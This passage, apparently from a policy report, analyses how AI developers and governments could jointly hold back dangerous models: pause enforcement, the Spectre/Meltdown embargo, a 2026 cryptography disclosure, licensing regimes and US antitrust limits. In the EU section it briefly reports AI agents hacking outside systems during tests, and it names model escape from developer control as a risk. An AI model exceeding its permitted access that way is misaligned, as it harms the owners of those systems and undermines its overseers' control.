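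The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors with government backing should be enough to check that American companies keep to these limits. Software could add evidence, for example by having a protected part of a chip certify which program it ran. An agreement with China would need stronger hardware checks, because a government can tamper with its own data centres or hide others from inspectors.

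Employees could also expose a secret training run. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, as in the earlier whistleblowing example, the chance that somebody does is 92% when 50 people know, but only 40% when ten people know because AI does most of the research. To deter a breach worth $1 billion, a forfeitable bond would have to exceed about $1.1 billion in the first case and $2.5 billion in the second. Automated research therefore makes a pause harder to enforce just when a pause becomes more useful, which is a reason to give auditors access before one is needed.

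The best combination for the five developers is probably an age limit on the models they use for AI research and a joint decision on publishing dangerous weights. Auditors can check the age limit without quantifying risk, as long as exceptions for safety work are few and need the evaluator's approval.

### Ending a pause

A pause may allow a lagging developer to keep working because its models are still below the limit. That developer then catches up while the leaders wait, which gives it a reason to vote for a longer pause. Resuming should therefore require only four of the five votes, so that a single laggard can't prolong the pause for its own benefit.

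Staff also go on thinking of better methods during a pause, and companies can stockpile training data and chips. If all five developers then restarted at full speed, their models could improve faster than they would have without the pause, leaving evaluators little time to react. The developers should therefore enlarge their training runs in stages when they resume, repeating the original test before each increase.

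## Holding back a shared secret: the Spectre and Meltdown embargo

In 2017 a group of technology companies, several of them direct competitors, kept two serious security flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, secret for seven months while they prepared defences. Security researchers call this an embargo, an agreement among everyone who knows a dangerous fact to keep it secret until a set date. Any one of the companies could have published the flaws alone, and doing so would have been as irreversible as publishing a model's weights. An embargo is less demanding than an agreement to pause development, because its members only have to keep quiet. But few other cases of rivals jointly delaying an irreversible step are as well documented, because Congress later made the companies explain what they had done.

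### The two flaws

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. Paul Kocher, who helped discover Spectre, explains in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* that the processor discards the results of a wrong guess but leaves traces behind. Meltdown and Spectre let a malicious program use these traces to read other programs' secrets, such as passwords. According to *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' website, Meltdown potentially affected almost every Intel processor made since 1995, and Spectre affected nearly all computers and smartphones. Software updates could block Meltdown. Spectre was harder to exploit but also harder to stop, and Kocher said most experts thought no update could fix it completely.

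### From June 2017 to January 2018

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The team normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, which would have been around the end of August. Because the defences were complicated, it extended the deadline twice, first to January 3, 2018 and then to January 9 (Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*).

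The companies told others about the flaws in stages. Intel (2018) explained in a letter to a House of Representatives committee that a core group first developed the defences. Intel then told certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, only what they needed to know to install these defences. The customers had to agree to keep the information confidential until January 9.

Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies, made a similar distinction, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018). Some of its partners design their own processors, and Arm could not determine whether those processors were vulnerable, so it told these partners within ten days. Partners that manufacture Arm's finished designs had no defences of their own to develop, and learned of the flaws only in January.

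| When they learned | Who |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm, then Arm's partners that design their own processors |
| Once defences were far enough along | Some computer makers and cloud providers |
| Late December 2017 | FreeBSD, a free operating system project |
| January 2018 | Arm's manufacturing partners |
| January 3, 2018 | US government response teams and the public |

Some of the work had to happen in public, because anyone can read proposed changes to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. The Linux defence against Meltdown grew out of KAISER, a patch that researchers in Graz, Austria, had published by mid-2017 to fix a different weakness. They did not yet know that it would also help against Meltdown (Taipei Times (2018)). The patch's original purpose provided an innocent explanation for it, but did not explain the hurry to adopt it.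 Willison (2018) quotes an observer who noticed that the patch looked like a security fix that developers were rushing to finish by a deadline.

The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on January 2, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that they moved the disclosure date up after outside experts worked out from the patches that processors had a critical flaw.

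### Why it lasted and why it broke

The embargo lasted 216 of the planned 222 days, mainly because the companies all wanted to keep the flaws secret until then. Early publication would have exposed their own customers to attack and gained them nothing. They also needed each other, since the defences generally required changes to both processors and operating systems. Few organisations knew about the flaws at first, and everyone who was told knew when the embargo was due to end.

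Project Zero, the Google team that set the disclosure date, had no processors to sell, which probably mattered. The chip makers could keep selling vulnerable products during the embargo, so they had little reason to hurry. Without an outside deadline, the companies keeping the secret could easily have come to prefer never publishing. Project Zero was not fully independent, because Google had its own cloud computers and operating systems to protect, but that gave it a reason to want a fix quickly.

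The companies could not hide the Linux patches or stop other people from finding the same flaws. Three teams found Meltdown independently, and two people independently found Spectre. Art Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle security flaws. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), he told the Senate that public information had started to appear in November 2017, and that a secret of this size was unlikely to survive a long embargo.

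A secret like this is also worth money to the people who know it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Reed, senators asked for an investigation into the Intel chief executive's sale of more than $20 million in company securities on November 29, 2017. News reports suggested the sale followed an automatic trading plan, but the instructions reportedly dated from October 30, months after Google's report to Intel. An embargo agreement should bar anyone who knows the secret from setting up or changing such a plan.

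### Who was left out, and what Congress heard

DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, complained that the "strict embargo" had made it hard to assess the danger to its customers (Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*). Larger competitors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft had advance warning, so the embargo gave them a commercial advantage, even if nobody intended it.

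CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's response team, both learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Google had left it to the chip makers to tell governments. Intel wrote that it had planned to brief them before January 9, but the leak came first.

On January 24, 2018, the leaders of the House committee asked seven companies to say who had proposed the embargo, when they had told the response teams, and whether anyone had considered its effect on hospitals and power companies. Intel replied that the risk to most industrial control systems was probably low, and that warning their operators would have made a leak more likely without producing a defence any sooner.

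At a Senate hearing in July, chairman John Thune said only IBM had reported telling the US government about the flaws in advance, while some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known before the public did (MeriTalk, 2018). Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Intel declined to testify. Thune still hoped the industry would change its habits without a new law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

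Intel's argument about leaks is reasonable, but it covers only the people who develop a defence. Those who install it also need time to test it. One early update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. Manion attributed such failures partly to short notice and partly to the difficulty of the problem, so more notice would have prevented only some of them.

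Manion's experience also suggests that companies can tell more people than Intel did. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence, and none by the government's response teams, though most of those secrets were probably less tempting than this one.

### Guidelines for telling many companies at once

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published guidelines specifically for disclosures involving many companies in June 2017, soon after the chip makers learned of the flaws. CERT/CC published a more general disclosure guide that August. Manion, whose team wrote the CERT/CC guide and who co-chaired two FIRST groups on disclosure, told the Senate that the problem was largely solved for cases with one researcher and one company, but not for cases with many companies.

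Manion recommended telling people in the order in which they can help:

1. The companies whose original product has the flaw, here the chip makers.
2. Companies that build on that product, such as makers of operating systems.
3. In rare cases, major service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and response teams.

A company that insists on publishing quickly can hear later than the others, shortly before the announcement. Manion also advised that the more people know, the shorter the embargo should be. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each company that knows has an independent 0.5% chance per month of letting the secret out:

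| Who knows | Chance that the secret lasts seven months |
|---|---|
| 5 companies throughout | 84% |
| 5 companies, then 100 for the last week | 75% |
| 5 companies, then 100 for the last month | 52% |
| 100 companies throughout | 3% |

Telling everyone at the start would almost certainly fail, whereas a late warning is an acceptable risk. But if the warning is planned for the last few days, the secret may come out first. Microsoft has a programme that tells qualified governments about flaws five days before publication, but Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early, a day before such a warning would have been due.

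The guidelines left unclear who should have been told. Intel cited the CERT/CC guide to defend telling only a small group, while Manion said that existing guidance already allowed for telling governments sooner. Five AI developers would therefore need to name the people they will tell and set dates for telling them, because agreeing to follow good practice is not enough.

The companies told more people the next time. When researchers found another variant of Spectre in 2018, Arm told the affected manufacturing partners about a month before publication. It also sent its chief architect to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security. Thune said several companies had warned the government more than a month ahead. Pressure from Congress seems to have worked without a new law, although warning one government department is a small burden on a company.

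### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two AI developers have since had to decide how to handle a dangerous discovery. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

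They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, did not name the algorithms, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The first public word came on December 2, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, published the statement. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the government's call for a faster switch to newer standards. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings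 spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that the warnings had caused confusion. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The two developers did not confirm that the weaknesses were real until December 5.

Announcing a weakness before everyone has a defence is usually a mistake, but here a defence already existed. Cryptographers had developed post-quantum standards to resist future quantum computers, and the different mathematics behind them does not share the weaknesses. Organisations still have to install these standards, and few will do so quickly without a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to them from several years away to the first half of 2027.

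In July 2026, Anthropic published two other attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). One attack weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other weakened a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Withholding details only when real systems are at risk is a sensible rule, and an evaluator could check most of it.

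Telling the government early corrected the most criticised mistake of 2017, but Fred Schneider of Cornell University pointed out at the National Academies workshop that governments could turn a flaw into a weapon if it is never published. Manion suggested that companies might tell only governments they trust to keep the secret and use it for defence, but outsiders cannot check whether the NSA is doing so.

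Anthropic and OpenAI also announced no date for publishing the details and did not say whether they had promised each other to withhold them. Their arrangement is therefore less definite than the 2017 embargo. It may also not last long, since two companies have already made such discoveries separately. If five other laboratories each had a 1% chance per month of doing the same, there would be a 30% chance that at least one succeeded within seven months. At 5% per month, the chance would be 83%. A fixed publication date, which an outside evaluator could extend, would show whether secrecy was still gaining time for defenders.

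### Where the comparison with a model release fails

An embargo delays disclosure of a flaw until people can protect themselves. The protection available in 2018 was incomplete, and Kocher estimated that manufacturers could take up to 30 years to stop making vulnerable processors. Still, the updates removed much of the danger. A similar delay can work for some dangerous AI models. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can give it to defenders first and release it more widely once they have fixed the worst flaws. But if a model helps people make biological weapons, there may be no equivalent of a software update, and the danger would be much the same after a seven-month wait.

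The financial incentives also differ. Chip makers kept their revenue during the embargo, whereas a developer that holds back a model loses sales. If the model would earn $100 million a month, a seven-month delay would cost $700 million, and rivals would gain from it. Axios reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were aiming for potentially record-breaking stock market listings soon, which makes a long delay even harder.

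The companies in 2017 also agreed about the danger. Arm confirmed the flaws within days, and nobody seriously argued for publishing them at once. In the running example, lowering the true value from −1 to −3 would make the harm obvious to nearly everyone and cut the chance that somebody acts from 58% to 0.7%. The embargo is therefore weak evidence that developers would hold back a model if they disagreed about its danger.

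An embargo-style deadline would be dangerous for model weights. Project Zero publishes flaws when time runs out, whether or not the companies are ready, and this threat makes them work faster. A group of AI developers could use the same rule for a flaw that others are likely to find anyway. When a deadline for weights expires, the group should test and vote again, and keep the weights private unless it approves their release.

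## Licensing by a single public authority

A licensing law forbids anyone to take a particular action without first getting a public authority's permission. Voting rules, pauses and embargoes all need the developers' agreement, so a developer can refuse and carry on alone, but a licensing law binds that developer too. The authority can demand test records that rivals would not show each other, and courts can punish anyone who ignores its decisions. But the authority's single judgement replaces five, and any mistake it makes affects every developer.

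### The steps of a licence

The law must first specify what triggers the licence requirement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. Officials can check computing power early, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. A test of dangerous abilities is more relevant, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the law applies. Officials could use computing power to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which models need a licence before their developers publish the weights.

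The applicant then has to show that the action is safe enough. Under aviation rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. An applicant that wants to publish weights could instead show what an expert team can do with the model after removing its safeguards, and how much more this is than the team could do with models that are already public.

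The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the authority makes its own estimate of an action's value, with the same typical error of 1 as a developer. If the applicant bears the burden, the authority approves only when its estimate is above +0.5. If the government bears it, the authority can refuse only when its estimate is below −0.5. For actions worth −1 and +1, the error rates are:

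| Who bears the burden | Harmful action is approved | Good action is refused |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 6.7% | 31% |
| Neither side | 16% | 16% |
| The government | 31% | 6.7% |

If good and harmful applications are equally common, putting the burden of proof on the applicant is better than putting it on neither side when a false approval is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a false refusal. Most irreversible actions probably meet that threshold.

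A time limit protects applicants from endless delay, but the law must also say whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. American drug law does both. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. An AI licensing law could likewise treat a missed deadline as approval for a limited hosted release and as refusal for publishing weights.

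Appeals can make harmful approvals more likely because only rejected applicants tend to bring them. If a second body with independent errors reconsidered every refusal from scratch, the harmful action would be approved 29% of the time instead of 16%. A reviewer should therefore look for legal mistakes, bias or new evidence, and outsiders should be able to challenge an approval before it takes effect.

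The authority can also revoke a licence if a danger appears later, although this only helps with hosted models.

### Drug approval and aircraft certification

Drug companies test a new drug on larger and larger groups of people before the FDA decides whether they can sell it. Some dangers still appear only afterwards. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a significant safety problem, but companies withdrew only three for safety reasons. The others mostly needed stronger warnings, so few of the approvals were clearly mistakes.

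Wrongful refusals are harder to count because nobody learns what a refused drug would have done. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, Sacks and colleagues (2014) looked at 302 first applications for new drugs. The FDA turned down half of them at first and later approved 71 of those, with a median delay of 435 days. Some of the delays were useful, since companies often had to find the right dose or supply better evidence, but in the meantime patients went without drugs that the FDA eventually approved.

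The right balance also differs between drugs. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they put the best limit at about 25%. Officials have little reason to go that far, because the public blames them for a harmful drug and rarely notices a helpful one that never reached patients. An AI authority would probably develop the same bias toward caution, which would do some good for irreversible actions but a lot of harm if the licence also covered routine releases.

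Aircraft certification relies more on detailed design standards, and its record is better. Large US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. The worst recent false approval was the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after software responding to faulty sensor data pushed their noses down.

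The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and that Boeing had withheld important information. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's original approval and so repeated its mistake. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

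The FAA has also kept useful equipment out of aircraft. In 2014 it simplified its approval rules for a cockpit instrument that helps pilots of small planes avoid a stall, because the old rules had discouraged owners from installing it.

Neither aviation licensing nor drug licensing fits AI well. Aviation standards draw on a century of accidents, and a drug trial exposes a limited number of people before millions take the drug. The nearest equivalent to a drug trial would be to require developers to host a model for several months before releasing its weights. This would show what users try to do with the model, but not what they could do after removing its safeguards.

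### What the authority needs to know

In the running example, handing the decision to any single judge, including an authority with one estimate of its own, cuts the risk from 58% to 16%. To do better, the authority needs the developers' evidence as well, so that independent errors can cancel out:

| What the authority uses | Harmful action is approved | Good action is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 16% | 16% |
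| Its own and five developers' estimates, with independent errors | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| The same six, with a correlation of 0.5 between all errors | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| The same six, with a correlation of 0.5 between developers' errors only | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The last row assumes that the authority gives its own estimate more weight than any one developer's, because its errors are independent of theirs. An authority that only repeats the developers' tests adds almost nothing to the average of their estimates, and relying on that average leads to approval of the harmful action 9.8% of the time. The authority should therefore spend its money on tests that the developers don't run. It also needs to know what the applicant's rivals know, so the law should let it demand their test results and private risk estimates, and should penalize false ones.

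These figures assume that at least one developer applies for a licence. If each of the five developers applies only when its own estimate is favourable, an authority using only its own estimate approves the harmful action 9% of the time overall. Racing companies might apply anyway, so 16% is the more cautious figure.

The authority could also recreate the unilateralist's curse by treating similar applications separately. If all five developers asked to publish equally dangerous weights and the authority judged each request with an independent error, it would approve at least one 58% of the time. To avoid this, the authority should record why it refused the first application and require later applicants to explain how theirs differ. However, if a consistent authority wrongly approves the first application, it will probably wrongly approve the other four too.

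### The United States: control without a licensing law

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, rules out mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the same section nonetheless provides for a government benchmark of the kind a mandatory system would need. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the benchmark is classified and measures cyber capabilities, and that developers may ask whether an unreleased model meets the definition. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological virus might not qualify.

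On June 12 the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The legal basis was weak. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that Commerce has said potential access does not count as a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

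At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such restricted releases to become the long-term default. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days.

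People with quite different politics have called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order set up involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but objects that this one decides alone and in secret. The administration finalised its framework in early August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

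Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. That seems right, since a developer can't prepare for a test with no published standard, and rivals learn little from an approval given without reasons. Both interventions concerned hosted models, and nobody outside the government knows whether it would try to stop a developer from publishing weights.

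The administration might not be able to openly make the system compulsory. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argues that mandatory licensing would need either an existing legal power, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. But an unofficial system could work without any company losing in court, as long as companies believe that refusing a request would hurt them more than accepting it.

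### The European Union: powers after release

The European Commission has clearer legal powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act had, since August 2, let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in California or New York.

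A developer does not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so this is not a licensing system. Fines can deter a reckless release of weights, but a market ban imposed after the release would come too late to undo it.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents hacked outside systems during tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission can act against a model on sale but may have little power over a more capable one still in testing.

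### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei's June 2026 essay called for AI regulation modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, and wrote that stricter rules might be necessary if models became a threat to humanity as a whole.

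A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on October 16, was much weaker. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce.

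In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that under Anthropic's draft bill the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for the models. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and some useful provisions on containment failures and automated research.

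Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and agreed that Congress should probably reconsider them. He promised to revise the parts of the draft bill that would override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some AI mistakes are permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

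Mowshowitz is right about irreversible actions, and the word "imminent" is an even bigger problem for model weights. Someone who downloads them might need a year to retrain the model and prepare an attack. The danger would not be imminent in the ordinary sense on the day of publication, and by the time it was, the court could do nothing about the copies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would license evaluators. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would also create a public register of frontier developers and define a critical safety incident by four triggers. Three of the triggers require no harm, so the government could learn of near misses.

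| | Permission needed before release? | Who can block a model? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | In effect, for some models | The administration | Unpublished |
| EU AI Act | No | The Commission | Breach of the Act or systemic risk |
| Amodei's June proposal | The model must undergo testing | The government, using outside assessments | Unacceptable risk in four areas |
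| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic risk from three causes |

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

A short automatic hold would give both sides much of what they want. The authority could block the publication of weights for, say, 30 days if it gave written reasons. It would then have to defend the decision before a judge, and the hold would continue until the judge ruled. The judge would consider whether the release could cause severe, irreversible harm, even if that harm was not imminent.

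The Constitution might require such a system. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. If the same rule applied to weights, Congress could not put the whole burden of proof on the developer. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave little room to regulate published weights.

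### Objections to a single authority

Large companies can often afford a licence more easily than small ones, and AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government licensing can come to protect incumbents from competition. This is a good argument against licensing ordinary AI products, but it is weaker for frontier models, since a $20 million evaluation adds only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. A start-up below the licensing threshold would not need a licence.

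Incumbents can also capture a regulator by making it lenient, as the 737 MAX case suggests. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that without licensing standards, evaluators would compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The authority could prevent this by assigning an evaluator to each application. The FRONTIER Act would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies.

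Political misuse is a more serious danger. A government that controls a company's main source of revenue can demand favours in return for approval, and the James Madison Institute warns that these could extend to what models may say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election. It also notes that the government was already in a legal and political fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. Without published reasons, Anthropic could not easily show that the restriction was retaliation, and the fight alone does not prove it.

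Narrow grounds for refusal, written reasons, the same tests for every company and quick access to a court would make it harder for the authority to abuse its power. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. These safeguards may not help a company that is afraid to sue, so the law should also require the authority to publish every refusal and condition, with only the dangerous details removed. Sharing the decision with developers or outside experts would be a further check.

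A public authority may also know less than the companies it regulates. Suppose its typical error is 2, twice a developer's. If it relied only on its own estimate, it would approve the harmful action 31% of the time. If it instead gave that estimate a suitably low weight and combined it with the five developers' estimates, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would approve the action 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than if it used the average of the developers' estimates alone. An inexpert authority can therefore still be useful if it recognizes that its own estimate is less accurate. It may also have classified information about attackers that no company has.

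The objection that supporters of regulation take most seriously is that licensing would be slow. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently act. But clinical trials take up most of a drug's seven to eight years, and the FDA aims to review a completed application for a new drug in about ten months. An AI authority would have far fewer cases. If each of the five developers applied twice a year, it would review ten applications a year, and with enough staff it seems achievable to review each in 30 to 60 days. Passing the law will probably take longer. Congress should therefore set the procedure by law and let the authority update the tests, which Anthropic's draft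 would not have allowed.

No national authority can license every developer. RANE warns that restrictions on American models could slow US companies and help Chinese ones. A developer abroad that trusted its own judgement would still take the harmful action 16% of the time, the same as a developer that stays outside a voting group. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points, for example by limiting a foreign developer's access to advanced chips.

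A refusal can quickly become pointless. In March 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The article appeared in November.

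## When US antitrust law forbids a joint veto

Without a licensing law, developers that want to decide jointly whether to publish a model's weights must do so by private agreement. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and a veto over each other's models looks a lot like a cartel's limit on production. The legal risk depends heavily on what they agree to. Sharing test results is probably lawful, but a binding veto could cost the developers hundreds of millions of dollars in damages.

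### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs such as customers can bring an antitrust case. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and an unlawful delay makes it worth 5% less to them for a year. Together they lose $240 million, so the award is $720 million, and they can collect all of it from any one of the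 companies involved.

The agreement doesn't have to be in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors. The letter, which named all eight as recipients, asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for top films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had the same proposal and that it would lose business if it complied alone.

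Companies may lawfully act alike if they have not agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had alleged no facts that pointed to an agreement.

Five developers that read the same test report and separately decide to wait are probably not violating US antitrust law. A developer that decides by itself to act only when its estimate of an action's value exceeds 1 is probably not violating it either. The legal problem begins when developers promise each other to do these things.

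OpenAI's charter comes close to this line by promising that if a safety-conscious project nears building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing without breaching section 1. But Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

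### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, the court condemns some types of agreement without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall under this rule.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it benefits competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts sometimes shorten this analysis to a "quick look" when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

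The choice of test often decides the case, because the per se rule lets plaintiffs skip the first step of the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a survey which found that plaintiffs had lost nearly all rule-of-reason cases over 45 years because they failed at that step.

The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could show on television. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued because they wanted to sell more of their games to television. The Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams must agree on some rules to have a product. The association still lost because the television limits were not necessary for college football.

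AI developers would struggle to get even that far, because they have sold competing models for years without a joint veto. They could also argue that judges have no experience with pauses triggered by a safety test, since courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they lack such experience. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees made a similar argument about health care, and the Supreme Court held that the per se rule does not have to be justified again for each industry.

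An agreement to slow down research can also be a restraint, even if every existing product stays on sale. In 1969 the Justice Department accused four American car makers and their trade association of having agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The case settled that year, so no court ruled on the merits. The alleged delay made the public less safe, whereas an AI pause is meant to make it safer. That difference matters only if courts accept safety as a defence.

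### Safety as a defence

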